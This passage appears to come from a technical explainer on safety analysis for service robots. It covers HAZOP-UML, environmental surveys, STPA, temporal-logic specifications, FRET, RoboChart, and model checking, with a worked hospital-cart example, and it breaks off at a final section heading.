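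*Experience with a Model-based Safety Analysis Process for Autonomous Service Robot* describes how the project combined HAZOP-UML with the preliminary analysis and fault trees. Guiochet, Do Hoang and colleagues (2013) report in *Model-Based Safety Analysis of Human-Robot Interactions* that by then the HAZOP-UML results had gone into a structured argument for the robot's safety, and the robot was in clinical validation.

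### What HAZOP-UML leaves out

Guiochet acknowledges two limits of the method. It covers only hazards that arise from the robot's tasks, not those of the machine itself, such as electrocution and explosion, which existing standards address. Turning the tables into a list of hazards also takes considerable expertise, because one row's cause is often another row's consequence. Guiochet counted falls caused by the robot and other falls as separate hazards because they need different remedies. Another analyst might have merged them and reported 15 hazards instead of 16, which is another reason not to read much into the totals.

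He considers his guide words sufficient to find all the major hazards, though he accepts that nobody can prove this. His evidence is that they worked in three projects, all with analysts his laboratory had recruited and trained. Independent teams might do better or worse, but they would be less familiar with what he hoped to find.

The most serious gap for a robot working among people is that neither the diagrams nor the tables explicitly describe the surroundings. Guiochet gives the example of lighting. The same task could go wrong in different ways in a bright room and a dark one, but the diagrams have no place to record the light level.

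Dogramadzi and colleagues had already made a similar criticism of the MIRAS results published before 2014. They found that those results covered only hazards of normal operation, and none from things in the room unrelated to the robot's task. Guiochet's later list partly addresses this criticism by including a collision with someone other than the patient, but it has no entry for a trailing cable or a dog.

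### Surveying the surroundings

Dogramadzi and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory took up this problem after a failure of their own. Between April and June 2011, they held six sessions to analyse a planned robot waiter that would take orders, fetch drinks from a bar and serve them. They applied SHARD's guide words to its tasks and got useful results, such as a requirement for proximity sensors on the arm to keep it from hitting the table.

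But the discussion kept drifting away from the guide words. If the robot crossed the room too fast, the team couldn't judge the consequences without knowing whether it would hit a chair, which would fall over, or a child, who could be badly hurt. SHARD's guide words helped the team identify internal errors but didn't help them list what might be in the room. The team worried that a manufacturer could fill in every row and wrongly believe the analysis was complete.

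The team distinguished *mission tasks*, which a robot performs to do its job, from *non-mission tasks*, which it performs to cope with everything else it meets. For the robot waiter, serving a drink is a mission task and getting around a spilled one is a non-mission task. A driverless railway needs few non-mission tasks because its builders keep people and animals off the track. A café owner can't keep the floor clear in the same way, and the team suspected that non-mission tasks might make up most of a robot waiter's tasks.

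Their environmental survey therefore starts with the surroundings and leaves the robot's internal faults for a later HAZOP or similar study. Analysts go through three classes of things that the robot could meet. For the hospital cart, the survey might produce these examples:

| Class | Subdivisions | Examples for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Areas, surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, anything else | A ramp, a freshly mopped floor, a glass door, low sun |
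| Obstacles and simple objects | Points, lines, surfaces and volumes, which may be fixed, movable or moving | A drip tube across the corridor, a spilled tray, a parked bed |
| Agents, which move with a purpose | Automatic machines, robots, animals, humans | A cleaning robot, a guide dog, a nurse stepping out of a doorway |

For each item, the analysts write down how the robot should deal with it, how that could fail, what harm could follow and what would prevent it. A HAZOP of the cart's signals could miss the nurse in the doorway, but this analysis includes her as one of the humans in the corridor, so the analysts have to ask what happens if she appears 0.4 m away.

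The classification by shape reflects how a robot's sensors would perceive things. Dogramadzi and colleagues argue that the scheme is complete because every object must be a point, a line, a surface or a volume. The categories do cover every object, but the analysts still have to think of the objects. "Volume" covers both a parked bed and a child hiding in a laundry basket, and most people who read the word will think only of the bed. The researchers call their choice of categories arbitrary and leave the analysts to supply the examples.

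### Trials of the survey

People other than its inventors first tried the survey at a workshop in Bristol in September 2011. A group of four spent less than two hours on the robot waiter. They identified broken glass and liquid on the floor, on which the robot could slip and fall over, and a doorstep that could make it fall onto someone. They needed the inventors' help to complete the form, and they ignored one column because they found it hard to fill in.

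Another group at the workshop studied a robot that would search collapsed buildings for survivors. One hazard was that the robot could fall down a vertical drop onto people below. The group suggested safeguards ranging from extra sensors to hooks at the back that would catch the edge. None of the researchers or supervisors knew enough about rescue work to judge whether they had found the important hazards.

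The largest trial was a 2012 master's project on a robot to guide elderly people around a care home. The student's list of surroundings included thick carpets, full-height mirrors, guide dogs, visitors' children who might play with the robot, and salty air near the coast. The worksheet for a staircase covered a robot that doesn't notice the stairs and one that mistakes them for a wall, with safeguards such as a baby gate at the top and a sensor that points at the floor. The student compiled the list of surroundings by brainstorming, without surveying a care home.

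Participants said the method made them consider things they might otherwise have overlooked. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because no other group analysed the same robots without the survey and nobody compared the results with real incidents. The examples are the best argument for the method. A mirror or a doorstep would not come up in a discussion of the speed command, but both are obvious once someone asks what is in the building.

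The survey also requires more work as a robot takes on more tasks in more places. Dogramadzi and colleagues think designers of a fairly simple robot with a few tasks in predictable surroundings could use the survey to show they had taken all reasonable steps, but they do not think this claim would be credible for more sophisticated robots.

### STPA and unsafe control actions

Dogramadzi and colleagues also suggested that Leveson's approach to accidents might help find non-mission hazards. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats an accident as a failure of control, which fits her view that accidents can happen even when every part works.

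An STPA team first decides which losses and hazards it wants to prevent. It then draws the system as a set of control loops, in which each controller gives commands, receives feedback and acts on its picture of the process it controls. People can be controllers too. The nurse with her hand near the emergency button controls the cart, and her picture of it may be out of date. For each command, the team asks in which situations it would be unsafe. Leveson distinguishes four ways in which this can happen, shown here for the cart's stop command:

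| How the command can be unsafe | Example for "stop" |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when safety requires it | A bed is less than 0.6 m ahead, and the cart keeps driving at full speed |
| The controller gives it when it creates a hazard | The cart stops in a fire door during an evacuation |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A nurse steps out 0.4 m ahead, and the stop comes too late to avoid her |
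| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The brakes release while someone is still in front of the cart |

Finally, the team looks for how each of these could happen. For the parked bed, the controller gives no stop command because its distance reading is old and still shows a clear corridor. A HAZOP team finds the same problem from the opposite direction, by asking what "No, distance reading" would lead to.

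The methods differ more in the case of the nurse. Analysts using STPA judge the stop command against the true situation in the corridor, where it comes too late. A HAZOP team could find the same problem by choosing the nurse's distance as a parameter, but in STPA the question of whether the command comes too late follows directly from the hazard.

HAZOP has an advantage over STPA when nobody has thought of the hazard yet. "Less, distance reading" led the cart's team to consider unnecessary stops, and then the possibility that staff would disable the sensor. An STPA team would pursue an unnecessary stop only if it had linked such stops to a hazard on its list. The fire door is in the table above only because someone had already realised that a blocked exit was dangerous.

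Guiochet regards STPA as close to his own method, since both combine guide words with a model of the system. He objects that STPA doesn't describe scenarios of use and that calling a patient a "controller" is unclear when the patient and the robot physically support each other. The second objection has some merit for MIRAS, because a patient who leans on the handles is simultaneously giving a command, receiving help and at risk of falling. The control loop is a natural description of the cart, since staff mostly load it, send it off or press a button.

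Guiochet also sees a difference in purpose, with STPA concentrating on the chain from cause to consequence and HAZOP-UML aiming only to find hazards and hazardous situations. He is comparing a rival method with his own, and he didn't run both on the same robot. His reasons suggest choosing by the kind of robot and question, but a team could also use the two methods in sequence. HAZOP-UML's use cases would show the team what patients and staff do with the robot, and STPA's control loops would help it work out why a command could come at the wrong moment.

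## Writing a safety rule that a machine can check

HAZOP and STPA teams write their results in ordinary prose. "The cart must not keep moving on a stale reading" is clear enough for people to discuss, but before a program can check it, someone has to decide whether a single stale reading counts and whether creeping counts as moving. Writing a *formal specification* requires these decisions, because every statement in it has one exact mathematical meaning. Model checking needs a formal specification of the system and another of the property the system should have.

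### The system as states and transitions

A specification usually defines a system's possible states, the states it can start in, and its *transitions*, the steps it can take from one state to another. The cart starts in Idle with a commanded speed of 0, and each control step is one transition. From Drive, the model has a transition for each of the 12 possible input combinations. For example, a fresh "near" reading with the button released takes the cart from Drive to Slow.

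Some steps depend on things the model leaves out. None of the five variables records whether a job is waiting, so the model lets a cart in Idle either stay there or set off. Engineers call such a choice *nondeterministic*, and a proof has to cover every option.

Notations vary a good deal. Luckcuck and colleagues list Petri nets for football-playing robots and timed automata for small robots that stand in for a goods transport system. Both notations describe a system as states and transitions.

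### Invariants, safety properties and liveness properties

An *invariant* is a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach, such as "if the reading is blocked, the commanded speed is 0". Anyone can check it on a single state without knowing what came before.

A *safety property* requires that "something bad never happens" (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*). Every invariant is a safety property, but some safety properties concern the order of events, such as "the cart never goes straight from Fault to Drive". A trace that breaks a safety property does so at a particular step, and no later event can undo the violation.

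A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, for example that a stopped cart moves again. No finite trace can violate such a property, because the cart might still set off at the next step. Specifications need liveness properties because a cart that never leaves Idle satisfies every rule about when it must not move.

"Safety" and "liveness" are terms from logic, and they don't correspond exactly to danger to people. For example, "the cart never takes linen to the wrong ward" is a safety property and "the alarm eventually sounds" is a liveness property, even though people's safety depends more on the alarm.

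### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if–then). An LTL formula is true or false at each step of an infinite trace.

| Formula | When it is true at a given step |
|---|---|
| X p ("next") | p is true at the next step |
| G p ("globally") | p is true at this step and every later one |
| F p ("finally") | p is true at this step or some later one |
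| p U q ("until") | q is true at this step or some later one, and p is true at every step before that |
| p R q ("release") | q is true up to and including the first step at which p is true, or for ever if p never is |

A system satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the start of every trace the system can produce. The definitions of the operators need care. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (Petzold and von Hanxleden, 2024) describes a version of "p until q" in which p must still be true at the step where q becomes true, which the usual definition does not require.

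### Three rows of the cart's worksheet

In the formulas below, "stopped" means that the commanded speed is 0.

| Worksheet row | Rule | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| More, speed command | In Slow, the command never exceeds 0.3 m/s | G(Slow → speed ≤ 0.3) |
| No, distance reading | The cart does not move on a stale reading | G(stale → stopped) |
| Early, speed command | An idle cart does not set off until the nurse confirms that loading is finished | G(Idle → (confirmed R stopped)) |

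The table's formula for Slow is an invariant copied from the worksheet. The team left open how many stale readings should stop the cart, and G(stale → stopped) requires a stop after just one. If that proved too disruptive, the team could tolerate a single stale reading by using G((stale ∧ X stale) → X stopped) instead. On the trace with the parked bed, G(stale → stopped) is already false at 0.1 s, when the flag is stale and the command is 1.0 m/s.

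The loading rule needs a sixth variable, "confirmed", which turns true when the nurse confirms and stays true until the job ends. This doubles the number of combinations to 360. The formula uses R because U would require the nurse to confirm eventually, so a cart that waited all night for her would break the rule.

Other rows can't be written as formulas about these variables. The row about the glass door compares the reading with the true gap, which an engineer would first have to add to the model.

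### A plausible formula that is wrong

Suppose the sensor sometimes reports an obstacle that isn't there, though never for more than two readings in a row. The engineers therefore allow the controller to wait for a third blocked reading before it stops. At 0.3 m/s, the wait costs only 6 cm. Somebody writes the rule as "after a blocked reading, the cart must stop within two steps" and translates it faithfully:

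G(blocked → (stopped ∨ X stopped ∨ XX stopped))

This looks reasonable, but it only requires the cart to be stopped at one of the three steps. A better version requires it to be stopped at the third blocked reading in a row, and at every blocked reading after that:

G((blocked ∧ X blocked ∧ XX blocked) → XX stopped)

The table applies the part inside G to each step of a trace in which the cart stops, lurches forward and stops again.

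| Step | Distance reading | Commanded speed | "Within two steps" | "By the third reading" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | near | 0.3 m/s | True: not blocked | True: not blocked |
| 1 | blocked | 0.3 m/s | True: stopped at step 2 | False: blocked at steps 1, 2 and 3, but moving at step 3 |
| 2 | blocked | 0 | True: stopped now | True: stopped at step 4 |
| 3 | blocked | 0.3 m/s | True: stopped at step 4 | True: stopped at step 5 |
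| 4 | blocked | 0 | True: stopped now | True: stopped at step 6 |
| 5 onwards | blocked | 0 | True: stopped now | True: stopped throughout |

A G formula is false if any entry is false, so "by the third reading" rejects this trace and "within two steps" accepts it. "Within two steps" is too lenient, because it would accept even a cart that moved for two steps out of every three. Such a cart would cover the last half metre to a patient in roughly two and a half seconds. The rule is also too strict, because it would force a stop after a single false reading, which the engineers wanted to avoid.

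The "by the third reading" rule still allows a cart to stop at the first blocked reading, move at the second and stop for good at the third. If the team wants to rule this out too, it can add G((blocked ∧ stopped) → X(blocked → stopped)), which keeps a stopped cart stopped while the way is blocked.

### Formulas that are true because nothing happens

An if–then statement is true whenever its condition is false. If a programmer writes the Fault mode but forgets to include a way to enter it, the formula G(Fault → stopped) is true of the controller, and so is G(Fault → speed = 1.0). Logicians call such formulas *vacuously* true.

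A model checker would report success for both. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) describes this as a major problem in practice, because a system can pass the check without meeting the intended requirement. The simple remedy in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) is to check the claim that the condition never arises. If G ¬Fault is true, the proof about Fault is worthless.

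### Deadlines and probabilities

LTL counts steps, so a limit of 30 seconds for the cart would need a chain of 300 X operators. Real-time logics put the limit on the operator instead. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, formalised requirements from a hazard analysis of a robot that helps people get dressed. One requirement was that the robot take corrective action "in a timely manner", which became, in outline:

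G(need arises → F≤30 s action taken)

The 30 seconds came from an expert's experience with laboratory dressing experiments. In another requirement, the researchers translated "timely" as five control steps. Such differences can go unnoticed in prose because, unlike a formula, it doesn't require a number.

Some rules can't hold every time because sensors are imperfect. The dressing robot had to detect potential collisions "with a high level of accuracy", which the researchers expressed as a probability:

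P≥1(G(potential collision → P≥0.9(detected)))

The inner part of the formula requires at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting each potential collision, and the outer part requires this to hold throughout with probability 1. A robot that missed one potential collision in ten would satisfy the formula, though many people would not call that high accuracy.

The position of the probability matters too. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, warn against applying the probability to the whole requirement, as in P≥0.9(G(potential collision → detected)). If potential collisions arose in only 5 per cent of dressings, a robot that never detected any would satisfy this formula, because the other 95 per cent would contain nothing to detect.

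### Assumptions about the surroundings

A model checker considers every input that the model allows, including a bed that stays in front of the cart for ever. The liveness property G(Stop → F Drive) therefore fails even for a perfect controller. To get a useful answer, an engineer has to state what the corridor must provide:

G F(clear ∧ fresh ∧ released) → G(Stop → F Drive)

"G F" means "infinitely often". The formula requires the cart to resume driving after every stop, provided it keeps getting fresh, clear readings with the button released.

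Assumptions like this are unavoidable, but a proof that relies on a false one may not hold for the real robot. If someone assumed that the data link always delivers new readings, the rule would become G fresh → G(stale → stopped). The first version of the controller, which drove into the bed, satisfies this formula. The people who know the building and its equipment should therefore review the assumptions as carefully as the rules.

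### Structured English

Few engineers write temporal logic fluently. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand linear temporal logic (LTL), found that most errors occurred when people translated English into formulas, and that researchers in formal methods and robotics made mistakes similar to those of learners.

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets people write in a restricted form of English, called FRETISH, and generates the formula. Each requirement names a component and a response, and can also have a mode, a condition, a probability and a timing. Two of the cart's rules could read:

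- `in Slow mode Cart shall always satisfy speed <= 0.3`
- `whenever stale Cart shall immediately satisfy stopped`

FRET rules are easy to read, but each word has a fixed meaning that a newcomer might not expect. If the writer leaves out "immediately", FRET defaults to "eventually", and the cart may drive on with a stale reading for hours. If the writer replaces "whenever" with "upon", the rule applies only at the step when the flag turns stale, so the cart could stop for one step and then set off again.

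One requirement for the dressing robot is that it stop immediately "upon" losing track of the user. The formula that FRET generated constrains the robot only at the step when tracking is lost, or at the first step if tracking is already lost then. A robot could satisfy the formula by stopping for one step and then moving again while it still cannot locate the user's arms. Another requirement might rule this out.

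Chakraborty and colleagues started with 146 requirements in prose. The requirements about the robot's own deviations came from an analysis using SHARD guide words, and the rest came from analyses of human error. Two researchers translated them over ten weeks and spent about ten hours discussing unclear wording with an expert on the robot. They ended up with 117 different FRETISH requirements because some hazards led to the same rule. For example, the robot had to pause and remind the user to keep still both for "user obstructs path" and for a similar hazard at another stage of dressing. About 70 per cent of these requirements used "immediately" or "before", which suggests that most of the rules concern prompt reactions or the order of events.

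FRET can also check whether any controller could satisfy a whole set of requirements. For the dressing robot, this check found that one rule contradicted two others. The first required the robot to confirm a command immediately if there was ambiguity or risk, while the other two required it to use several forms of communication before confirming. In four of the six groups of requirements, the check also found problems at the first step, because nobody had specified the robot's starting situation. The check timed out on some other parts and ignored probabilities, so the set may contain further conflicts.

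Mavridou and colleagues could write 334 of 391 probabilistic requirements in FRETISH. Most of the others needed kinds of time limit that FRETISH lacks, such as "between 0.5 and 2 time units". The researchers also tested FRET's translations on randomly generated models and found errors in their own formulas, including one that they say a reader could easily have missed.

### RoboChart

Engineers use FRET mainly to write properties, and RoboChart, a graphical language from the University of York, to specify the controller. In RoboChart they draw state machines much like those in UML, and a program called RoboTool generates a mathematical model from the drawing.

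RoboChart can specify timing precisely. In *Automatic Property Checking of Robotic Applications*, Miyazawa, Ribeiro and colleagues use it to model a robot that drops a flag where it detects a dangerous gas. A *budget* sets how long an operation takes, and a *deadline* sets how much longer the robot's hardware may take to complete it. With a budget of two time units and a deadline of one, the flag must drop after two to three units. The mathematical model represents each unit as an event called "tock", and no further tock can occur once the deadline has passed.

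RoboTool generates some checks without anyone having to write a formula. One tests for deadlock, in which the controller can do nothing more, and another tests for modes that the controller can never enter. The second would reveal the cart's missing route into Fault. Before running a check, engineers must give every constant a value and every type a finite range. The default range for whole numbers is 0 to 2, so a check that passes with that range could still miss an error that first appears at 3.

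In *Formal design, verification and implementation of robotic controller software*, Li, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) also generate the robot's code from the RoboChart model. This avoids mistakes a programmer might make when turning the verified model into code by hand.

### Formulas from STPA

STPA's four kinds of unsafe command are regular enough for a program to translate into LTL. In *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016), the analyst lists combinations of the controller's variables and marks those in which giving or withholding a command would be hazardous. Software then produces the LTL formulas. For example, if "go" is hazardous when the way is blocked, the formula is G(blocked → ¬go).

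Commands that come too late are harder. For the cart's stop command, their rule would produce this:

G((blocked → stop) ∧ ¬(blocked U stop))

Petzold and von Hanxleden point out that this rejects harmless traces, including one in which the stop command comes immediately. The problem goes further than their examples, because the formula can hold only if the cart is never blocked. Whenever the way is blocked, the left half requires a stop command at that step, but that command makes "blocked U stop" true, which the right half forbids.

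Their replacement looks only at the moment when the way becomes blocked and requires the command then:

(blocked → stop) ∧ G(¬blocked → X(blocked → stop))

A separate rule covers commands that end too soon. It has the same form as the rule that kept the cart from lurching, and together the two amount to G(blocked → stop). Automatic translation saves work and ensures that nobody forgets a row, but a mistake in the translation rule affects every formula derived from it.

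### How accurately language models translate

Language models can translate unrestricted prose into LTL, but their measured accuracy depends heavily on the test. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that its system produced the exact reference formula for about 95 per cent of short, regular sentences with abstract placeholders. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found that accuracy fell sharply when systems also had to connect the words to things in a specific environment. In such a test, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced well-formed formulas 93.7 per cent of the time, but only 27.8 per cent of its outputs had the right meaning. The general-purpose models in that comparison did worse, but they date from 2024.

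Newcomb and Ochoa tested more recent models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and judged the resulting 450 formulas by hand. Success at the first attempt ranged from 63 per cent for GPT 5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT 5.2. Newer models may well do better, and 15 requirements is a small sample.

The models did worst, at 17 per cent, on a requirement to allow manual override except under two conditions. A typical wrong answer required override to be available when neither condition held, but didn't forbid it when one did. The equivalent mistake for the cart would be to write G(clear → may move) for "the cart may move only if the way is clear". A model checker would then pass a cart that also moved when the way was blocked. The reviewers found 23 errors that could make a formula true even though the system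 violated the requirement. These errors are the most dangerous because the result looks like a proof of safety.

Language models also confuse states with events, as people can confuse "whenever" with "upon". In *ReasonSTL* (2026), GPT-5.4 translated "if the current surges past 75 amperes" as the moment the current crosses 75 amperes, but the requirement covered the whole time the current was above that level.

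Asking about unclear wording seems to help. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites 86 per cent accuracy when a person could resolve ambiguities during the translation and 44 per cent otherwise. Mavridou and colleagues also got better results in one project by having a model write FRETISH first, and an engineer who doesn't know LTL can read that intermediate step.

### Rules that nobody wrote

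Better translation does not help with a hazard missing from the worksheet. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), which draws on four case studies, calls knowing which properties to specify one of the biggest bottlenecks in formal methods. If nobody thinks of a rule, it is never written as a formula, and proving the other formulas does not show whether the controller follows it.

The cart could satisfy all three formulas from its worksheet and still block a fire door. If its reading goes stale in the doorway, G(stale → stopped) requires it to stop there and block the door.

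## How model checking works

In the early 1980s, Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France independently invented model checking. Until then, verifying a program meant writing a mathematical proof by hand, and even a very short program could need several pages. *Model Checking*, which Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis wrote for their 2007 Turing Award, describes the alternative, which is to search a finite model automatically and return the trace that leads to any violation found.

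### Searching every reachable state

For an invariant, the algorithm is short:

1. Put the initial states on a list of states to explore.
2. Take a state off the list. If it breaks the invariant, stop and report the trace that led to it.
3. Otherwise, work out every state that can follow it in one step. Add those that have never been on the list, and note which state each one came from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty. The invariant then holds in every reachable state.

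The search must end, because the model has a finite number of states and each goes on the list only once. It also can't miss a reachable bad state, because the trace to that state starts from an initial state, which is on the list, and exploring each state along the trace puts the next one on the list.

The search depends on the program storing the states it has seen and recognising them when they recur, as *Control Explicit---Data Symbolic Model Checking* (2013) stresses. Otherwise, it could go back and forth between Drive and Slow forever. If the program explores states in the order it found them, its first counterexample is as short as possible.

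### A model of the cart and its corridor

The cart's most important rule, meant to protect people, is that the commanded speed must be 0 whenever something is actually less than 0.5 m ahead, whatever the distance reading. To express this rule, the model needs the true gap as an extra variable. This variable has the same three values as the distance reading, so the model has at most 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 540 states.

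Each control step then works as follows:

- **Corridor:** the true gap takes any of its three values. It can jump from clear to blocked, because a person can step out of a doorway.
- **Sensor:** its message either arrives or doesn't. If it arrives, the reading equals the true gap and the flag is fresh. If the data link drops it, the reading keeps its old value and the flag turns stale.
- **Everything else outside the software:** someone may press or release the button, a job may start or end, and the cart may break down, which puts it in Fault.
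- **Controller:** it chooses the mode and speed from the reading and the button. The first version ignores the flag.

Suppose the cart starts in Idle with a clear corridor, a fresh reading and the button released. The next state can have any of three gaps, the message can arrive or not, the button can be pressed or released, and the cart can wait, set off or break down. That makes 36 possible next states, one of which is the starting state. A second step adds another 36 and a third adds none, so the search ends with 72 states. The other 468 combinations, such as those where a fresh reading differs from the true gap, can never occur in this model.

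The original rule, G(blocked → stopped), holds in all 72 states. The new rule, G(truly blocked → stopped), fails in two of them. In one, the cart is in Drive with an old "clear" reading, and in the other it is in Slow with an old "near" reading.

### The counterexample and the repair

This trace leads to the first of the two bad states. The button is released throughout.

| Step | What happens | True gap | Distance reading | Freshness flag | Mode and speed |
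|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The cart waits | clear | clear | fresh | Idle, 0 |
| 1 | A job starts | clear | clear | fresh | Drive, 1.0 m/s |
| 2 | The data link drops a message | clear | clear | stale | Drive, 1.0 m/s |
| 3 | A person steps out and the link drops another message | blocked | clear | stale | Drive, 1.0 m/s |

At step 3, the old "clear" is still in effect, so the cart keeps driving towards the person. A search for the shortest counterexample would return a stranger trace with one step, in which the job starts, the link drops a message and a person steps out, all in the same tenth of a second. A HAZOP team might dismiss this as too unlikely to discuss. But the search includes events regardless of their likelihood, and here it would reveal a separate hazard, in which the cart starts moving with someone standing right in front of it.

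The program found both traces without help, but only because the engineer had let the link drop messages.

The repair makes the controller stop the cart whenever the flag is stale. The repaired cart can still reach 72 states, and none of them breaks the rule. This is easy to confirm by hand. In Idle and Fault, the cart stands still. During a job, the controller commands a stop if the reading is stale. If the reading is fresh, it equals the true gap, so the controller stops if the way is blocked. A repair that covered Drive but not Slow would leave the second bad state, and the search would report it.

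### Checking a temporal formula

No single state can violate a liveness property such as G(Stop → F Drive). The model checker therefore builds a small automaton that accepts exactly the traces that violate the property, and runs it alongside the model.

For this rule, the automaton has to recognise traces in which the cart stops at some point and never drives again. Two automaton states are enough:

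- **Watching:** the automaton reads the trace without objection. Whenever the cart is in Stop, the automaton may guess that this is the stop from which the cart never recovers, and move to Stuck.
- **Stuck:** the automaton can continue only while the cart is not in Drive.

If some series of guesses keeps the automaton in Stuck for ever, the trace breaks the rule. The model checker explores pairs of one cart state and one automaton state, so the repaired cart has at most 72 × 2 = 144 pairs. An infinite trace through a finite number of pairs must eventually repeat one. To detect a violation, the model checker therefore only has to find a pair in Stuck that is reachable from the start and can lead back to itself. *Model Checking* (Clarke and Lerda, 2007) describes a common way to do this. Each time the search reaches an accepting pair (here, one in Stuck), a second search starts from that pair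 and tries to return to it.

The counterexample then consists of a finite beginning and a loop. For the cart, the beginning is a drive towards a parked bed, and the loop is a single step in which the cart stays in Stop and the bed does not move.

Assuming that the cart keeps getting fresh, clear readings with the button released rules out this loop, but the model checker finds another, in which the cart breaks down after a stop and stays in Fault because nobody resets it, even though the corridor ahead is empty. The rule also needs assumptions about maintenance and about jobs that end while the cart is stopped.

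In the worst case, the time this takes is proportional to the number of states in the model and doubles with each symbol added to the formula, according to *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013). Clarke and colleagues consider the doubling tolerable because formulas are usually short. *EnPAC* (2023) explains that many programs build the pairs as they search, so they can return a counterexample before they have constructed the whole set. A faulty controller can therefore take much less time to check than a correct one.

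### State explosion

The number of states in the model is the bigger problem. If the engineers add ten yes-or-no variables to the cart's model, such as whether the battery is low or a door is open, the maximum number of states rises from 540 to about 553,000, close to the million that Clarke and colleagues consider manageable for a program that lists states one by one. Adding 30 variables instead of ten raises the maximum to about 5.8 × 10¹¹. If the cart could reach all of those states, a program that explored a million per second would need nearly a week and, at five bytes per state, about 2.9 terabytes of storage. Each further variable would double the time and storage needed.

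Adding components has the same effect. Three carts with 540 states each can form about 157 million combinations. In general, *n* components with *m* states each can form up to *mⁿ*, and this exponential growth is called *state explosion*. Theoretical results show that no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case, though many real systems have enough structure to allow shortcuts.

#### Symbolic sets of states

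A *symbolic* model checker stores formulas that describe whole sets of states. "Speed = 0" describes 180 of the cart's 540 combinations. With 30 more variables, the same short formula describes about 1.9 × 10¹¹. The checker starts with a formula for the initial states and repeatedly extends it to include every state the system can reach in one more step. When the formula stops changing, it covers every reachable state.

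Model checkers usually store the formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no questions asked in a fixed order, with identical branches stored only once. Researchers first used these diagrams to check examples with more than 10²⁰ states, and later refinements raised this to more than 10¹²⁰.

However, nobody can be sure in advance whether a diagram will stay small. Its size depends heavily on the order of the questions, and a good order is hard to find. For some formulas, every order gives a diagram of exponential size. One example, from Clarke and colleagues, is the formula for the middle digit of the product of two binary numbers. A controller that multiplies a measured speed by a measured delay does this sort of arithmetic, so its model could have few variables and still be hard to check.

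#### Bounded search

In *bounded model checking*, the program looks only for counterexamples of up to *k* steps. It writes the existence of such a trace as one long formula:

initial(s₀) ∧ step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ bad(sₖ))

A satisfiability solver, which is a program, then looks for values that make the logical formula true. Any solution is a counterexample, because it gives the value of every variable at every step. Clarke and colleagues cite a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory cells, for which the formula had four million variables. The solver found a counterexample 37 steps long in 69 seconds.

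If the solver finds no solution, the controller could still fail at step *k* + 1. One hundred steps cover only ten seconds of the cart's operation, so the search would miss a counter that overflows after an hour. The result is a proof only if *k* is large enough to reach every state. For the small model of the cart, two steps are enough, as the search with the list showed. For larger systems, the required *k* is hard to calculate, and Clarke and Lerda note that the known upper limits are often so large that the solver runs out of time or memory before reaching them. Bounded search is therefore better at finding errors than at showing that there are none.

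#### Abstraction

The third remedy is to merge states that differ only in details irrelevant to the rule. The cart's model already does this with distance, since "near" stands for every gap from 0.5 to 2 m. According to Clarke and colleagues, merging is safe when every initial state and every step of the full system has a counterpart in the smaller model, and merged states agree on all the facts the rule mentions. If a rule about all traces holds in the smaller model, it then also holds in the full system.

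The reverse is not true, because the model can fail a check that the real controller would pass. Suppose a later version of the cart tolerates two stale readings in a row and stops at the third, so the controller has to count them. If an engineer leaves the count out of the model, the first stale reading looks the same as the second. The real cart can go from the first to the second without stopping, so the model allows it to go from "stale and moving" to "stale and moving" any number of times. The model checker then reports that the cart can drive on stale readings forever, although the real controller would stop it at the third.

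Engineers call this a *spurious* counterexample. A program can detect it by replaying the trace on the full system, where the trace fails at the third stale reading. The program then uses the failure to split some of the merged states, in this case by restoring the count, and checks the rule again. This works well if a few repetitions are enough, but otherwise the model grows back towards its original size and state explosion returns.

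### Time, probability and motion

The cart's model counts control steps and has no continuous time or motion. Engineers have extended model checking in three ways to include more of the physical world.

*Timed* models have clocks that can take any value, such as 0.15 s or 0.151 s, so they have infinitely many states. The model checker groups together timings that allow the same events in the same order, which often leaves a finite number of groups. *Model Checking Real-Time Properties on the Functional Layer of Autonomous Robots* turns a deadline into an invariant by adding an observer to the model. Suppose the cart must command a stop within 0.2 s of a button press. The observer would start a clock at the press, reset when the stop command came, and enter a state called "error" if more than 0.2 s passed first. The rule holds if the model can never reach "error".

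*Probabilistic* models attach a probability to each transition, so the checker returns a number instead of a yes or no. Luckcuck and colleagues list several uses of the probabilistic model checker PRISM on swarms of robots. The result is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. If the cart's link dropped one message in a thousand, independently each time, the chance of losing ten particular messages in a row would be 10⁻³⁰. But a busy link drops messages in bursts, so the real chance could be far higher.

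*Hybrid* models combine the controller's discrete choices with differential equations for the robot's movement. Most model checkers for hybrid models represent sets of positions and speeds as geometric shapes, made slightly too large so that they leave nothing out. Like abstraction, this can produce spurious counterexamples. In *Model Checking of Robotic Control Systems* (2005), Scherer, Lerda and Clarke instead extended a model checker for Java programs with a physical model of a line-following robot. Their method follows individual states by numerical simulation, which is faster, but Clarke and Lerda acknowledge that it introduces rounding errors and so can't yet guarantee correctness in every case.

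### A cart that passes the check and still hits someone

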